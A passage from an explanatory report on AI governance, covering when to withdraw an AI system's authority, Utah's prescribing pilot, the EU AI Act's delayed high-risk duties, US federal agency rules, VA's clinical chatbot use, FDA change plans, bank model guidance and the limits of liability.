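These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. The best trigger depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. If withdrawal means a week of extra checking, three errors is a reasonable trigger. If it means closing a service that people rely on, the company might respond to three errors by checking a larger sample, and withdraw authority only if that confirms a decline.

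Somebody also needs the authority to stop the system. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt to the Doctronic pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quotes their argument that every refill requires clinical judgment and that the state should have consulted them first. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still approving every renewal. They added that the board is advisory and that the AI office has "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot.

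The refusal was defensible at that stage, if the physicians were reviewing carefully. But the office that can end the pilot also approved it, and one of its stated aims is fostering innovation, so ending the pilot could look like admitting a mistake. The people who see errors first often have the least power. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in aviation and medicine showing that a large gap in rank can keep junior staff from raising concerns. One remedy is to let junior staff pause a single case or a small part of the task without permission, while someone senior decides whether to end the whole program. Utah partly does this by letting pharmacists send any AI-generated refill to a physician.

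Withdrawing an AI system's authority works only if people can take over its work. Suppose a prescribing system handles 5,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check a 10% sample. At five minutes per prescription, that takes about 42 hours a month. Going back to approving every prescription would take 417 hours, or 833 if two physicians must approve each one. Unless the company has physicians on standby, it will have to rush the reviews or make patients wait. Acne patients can wait a few weeks, but many patients with more urgent conditions can't.

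Switching to an older version of the software avoids the staffing problem, but the older version may be untested on current cases. Similarly, in the simulated hierarchies, replacements for demoted workers did not have to pass the test that their predecessors had failed.

People also need practice. Bara notes that a 2026 guide to AI for software teams recommends "manual days", on which staff do the work without AI. On the $50 task, a department with 1,000 cases a month could give one case in twenty to its staff. This would cost $195 a month more than giving every case to a system that errs on 5% of them. It would also keep the department's estimate of staff error rates up to date.

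## Laws and standards that require checks before deployment

Utah could make Nolla Health earn its authority in stages because the company needed a waiver of the state's prescribing rules. Most organizations need nobody's permission to give an AI system a new task. A few official rules do call for checks first, and they put the work on different people:

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | Binding in December 2026? |
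|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer, that the system meets the Act's requirements; some deployers, how it will affect people's rights | Mostly the developer itself; a regulator for the effects on rights | Not yet |
| US memorandum on federal agencies' AI | The agency that uses the system, test results and an impact assessment | A reviewer and a responsible official inside the agency | Yes |
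| US medical device rules | The manufacturer, that the device is safe and effective | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes, though the guidance on planned changes is advisory |
| US guidance on bank models | The bank, that the model performs as expected | The bank's own validators | No |

All of them have trouble with an organization that approves a system for one task and then uses it for another.

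### Intended use

A system's intended use is the job it is meant to do, including who will use it and under what conditions. Testers use this to decide which cases to include and which errors matter. Software for finding tumors in adults' lung scans has a clear intended use, so a hospital that tried it on children would know it was doing something new.

A general-purpose model has no such boundary. The same chatbot can draft a newsletter, summarize a patient's history or suggest a diagnosis, depending on what the user types. If an organization approves it for "helping staff write", almost any later use will seem to fit. Staff can start a new task without buying or installing anything, so nothing prompts a review.

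Organizations cannot test every possible use of an AI system, but they can list the uses they have tested and block or forbid the rest. The listed uses are the system's operating domain. A vendor's statement of intended use is a poor substitute for this list, because a vendor can advertise a product for everything or add a disclaimer that nobody should rely on it for medical advice.

### The EU AI Act

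The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for credit scoring, some police work and screening job applicants, and AI that keeps certain products safe.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a high-risk system must check it against the legal requirements, declare how accurate it is, and design it so that people can override or stop it. For most of the listed uses, the developer does this check without an outside inspector. An organization that deploys the system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organization finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the developer. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects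 on people's rights before first use and report the results to a regulator.

The system's design has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but this may not achieve much, since training doesn't prevent the bias. An organization would learn more by slipping known errors into the overseers' work and counting how many they catch.

Under the Act, an organization takes on the developer's duties if it changes the purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes the system high-risk. A company that bought a chatbot to answer staff questions and then used it to rank job applicants would have to do the same assessment as a maker of recruitment software, and few employers could do that without the vendor's help.

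This rule works only if the company notices the change. A recruiter can start pasting résumés into the chatbot without any manager having decided to use it for a new purpose. The Act's high-risk rules also leave out many tasks on which over-delegation loses money. For example, they would not normally cover a refund chatbot, whatever its error rate.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, and explains that companies needed technical standards and guidance first. That is a fair reason, since a developer can't easily test against an unfinished standard. But employers and lenders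 get another 16 months to adopt systems without these checks, and there is no compliance record for judging whether the duties work.

### US federal agencies

The American rules for federal agencies put the main burden on the agency that uses the system. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them out in a memorandum dated April 3, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum requires extra checks for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health, safety or access to services.

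Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. In the assessment, the agency states the system's intended purpose, compares its expected benefit with the agency's existing process, and explains why the data and the model suit that purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. If a vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can still test it by sending it questions and examining the answers.

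This comes close to a full deployment gate, but it lacks one main thing, a limit on errors. OMB sets no maximum error rate and does not tell agencies to set one. It also lets them support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of numbers, so an official could sign for a system without working out how often it may be wrong.

Pilot programs are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. Agencies need some way to try out AI systems, but the exemption doesn't specify how large or long a pilot can be.

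Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had done by the April 3, 2026 deadline and reported their replies in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete.

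Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new labels may well be correct, since drafting an email rarely affects anyone's rights. But if someone later uses Copilot to help decide who gets a job, somebody will have to notice that the label no longer fits.

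### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The best-documented example of an AI tool being used in ways its classification didn't cover comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs one of the largest American hospital systems. VA gave employees two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and some used them in patient care. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report by VA's inspector general, examined how the department had managed this.

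VA had classified a tool that transcribes patient visits as high-impact, so that tool needed testing and human oversight. It had not classified its chatbots that way, so it checked them less strictly, even though staff could use them for almost anything. Inspectors noted that the chatbots "are not designed specifically for clinical use" and that VA did not centrally evaluate their output, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026).

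VA OIG reports that VA's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the answers. The comparison is fair when a doctor only consults a chatbot, such as by asking about a drug and then looking up the dose, and hospitals don't run trials of search engines. But a chatbot can also summarize a patient's record, and a doctor who relies on the summary without reading the record has delegated the task. If the summary leaves out an allergy, nothing on the page prompts the doctor to look for one.

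OMB's memorandum requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for "changes to the context of use", which might have caught this. But the rule covers only systems that an agency has already classified as high-impact, so it did not require VA to watch the chatbots for the change that would have made them high-impact.

The same memorandum told agencies to remove barriers to AI, and the inspectors concluded that this emphasis had influenced VA's decisions. Leaders put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical", according to the report, as quoted by FedScoop. It is hard to know whether the chatbots' errors harmed any patients, because VA had no AI-specific way for staff to report safety problems in AI-generated documentation.

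### Waivers and labels

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a check for a particular system by explaining in writing why the check would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

In April, FedScoop found very few waivers in use. One waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact. The small number of waivers doesn't show that agencies were completing the checks, because they don't need a waiver for a system they classify as not high-impact.

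Homeland Security has since gone further, with an October 2026 update to its AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). OMB's memorandum also makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, and an officer who wants to show that AI use is growing is a poor choice to decide which checks to waive.

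The high-impact label can also depend on how much a human reviewer does. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of job applicants are probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). If an AI system ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications to decide whom to interview, the system has in effect rejected the other 480, even though officially it only supported the evaluation.

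### Planned changes to medical software

American manufacturers generally need FDA authorization to sell AI software that counts as a medical device and carries significant risk. When the software keeps improving, filing a new application for every update would be slow.

The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the modifications it expects to make and how it will assess each one, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application, according to Ballard Spahr. For example, the maker of a lung-scan program might plan to retrain it for a new scanner and commit, before seeing any results, to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of the tumors in 1,000 test scans.

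The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, but the requirement to get authorization for the device is.

A change plan covers new versions of the software, not new uses for it. A manufacturer that wanted to sell the lung-scan program for finding heart disease would normally have to apply to the FDA again, but a hospital could usually use it that way without applying, because American law lets doctors use authorized devices for purposes the label doesn't cover. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't promote for diagnosis will usually not count as a medical device, even if many doctors ask it for diagnoses.

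### Guidance for banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades to approve loans and detect fraud, and their supervisors wrote about the misuse of models long before chatbots. The main American guidance dated from April 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text states that "using a model beyond its intended purpose introduces additional uncertainty and risk." A bank that does this should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limits and may restrict its use in the meantime. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing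 in the bank to get things changed.

But the guidance does not apply to generative AI, which produces text and images, or to agents. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The best official advice about using a model for a new task therefore excludes the systems that are easiest to move to new tasks. Supervisors still expect banks to manage the risks of these systems under their general duties, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The Federal Reserve also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

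One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Under the framework, a bank "may" document what a system is for, what it is not for, and which actions it can take, both before deployment and after any material change.

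The framework suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure and the authority a system has, not by how sophisticated it is. OCC (2026) notes that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is the right way to set limits on errors, but the framework creates no requirements. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

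Outsiders can't easily tell how well the earlier guidance worked, because examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential. The new framework is a month old, so it has no record to judge.

### Whether liability is enough

Some critics of advance checks would let organizations deploy any AI system they choose and make them pay for the harm it causes. An organization usually knows its own task better than a regulator does. If it expects to pay for every error, it has good reason to work out the break-even error rate itself. Without advance checks, it can also adopt a better model as soon as one appears.

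The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why liability alone can fail to prevent harm. An organization may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes, or it may escape a lawsuit. A start-up with $2 million in assets and a system that could do $10 million of damage can lose only a fifth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the damage.

Many victims also never learn that they have a claim. The passenger who sued Air Canada knew that its chatbot had given wrong information, but an applicant whom an AI system wrongly ranks 300th out of 500 gets only a rejection, with no sign of the error.

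Insurance could make liability more effective, because an insurer that has to pay for a client's errors will want to see tests. But standard policies leave significant gaps, according to American Banker. It also cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The growth probably began from a very low base, and the figure doesn't show how many plaintiffs won or whether companies became more careful.

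A record of tests before deployment can help a court establish what an organization knew, and the prospect of a lawsuit can give the organization a reason to test honestly.

### Paperwork and competition

Another objection is that approval rules turn into form-filling. The federal agencies' experience partly supports this, since several left entries out of their inventories or relabeled a system to exempt it from the rules. Forms also cost money. Suppose an assessment costs $50,000 and a department handles 1,000 cases a month. On the $50 task, the department would need almost 13 months of savings from a good system to pay for the assessment. On the $5,000 task, an assessment that kept out a system with a 5% error rate would pay for itself in about ten days.

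This is a good argument for exempting low-stakes tasks and for asking for test results instead of descriptions, but a weaker one against having rules at all. The deadline apparently led some agencies to withdraw systems, although they may have planned to retire a few of them anyway. VA's inspectors could also compare the written classifications with what staff were actually doing.

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies won't keep up voluntary checks under competition, because a company that spends two months testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. American policy still relies heavily on companies' cooperation. When the White House announced an agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with them rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order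 and industry accord*).

Voluntary checks can survive competition, and they are most credible where the organization bears the losses from its own mistakes. A bank that lends its own money loses when a model approves bad loans, so it has reason to validate the model whatever its rivals do. It has less reason to look for good customers whom the model wrongly turns away, because those customers bear much of the loss.

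Binding rules do not always ensure checks before deployment either. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems days before the main ones were due to take effect, and VA put speed ahead of safeguards although it had no competitors. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*, VA's health leadership planned guidance on clinical use of the chatbots in response to inspectors who did not report to the people promoting the chatbots.
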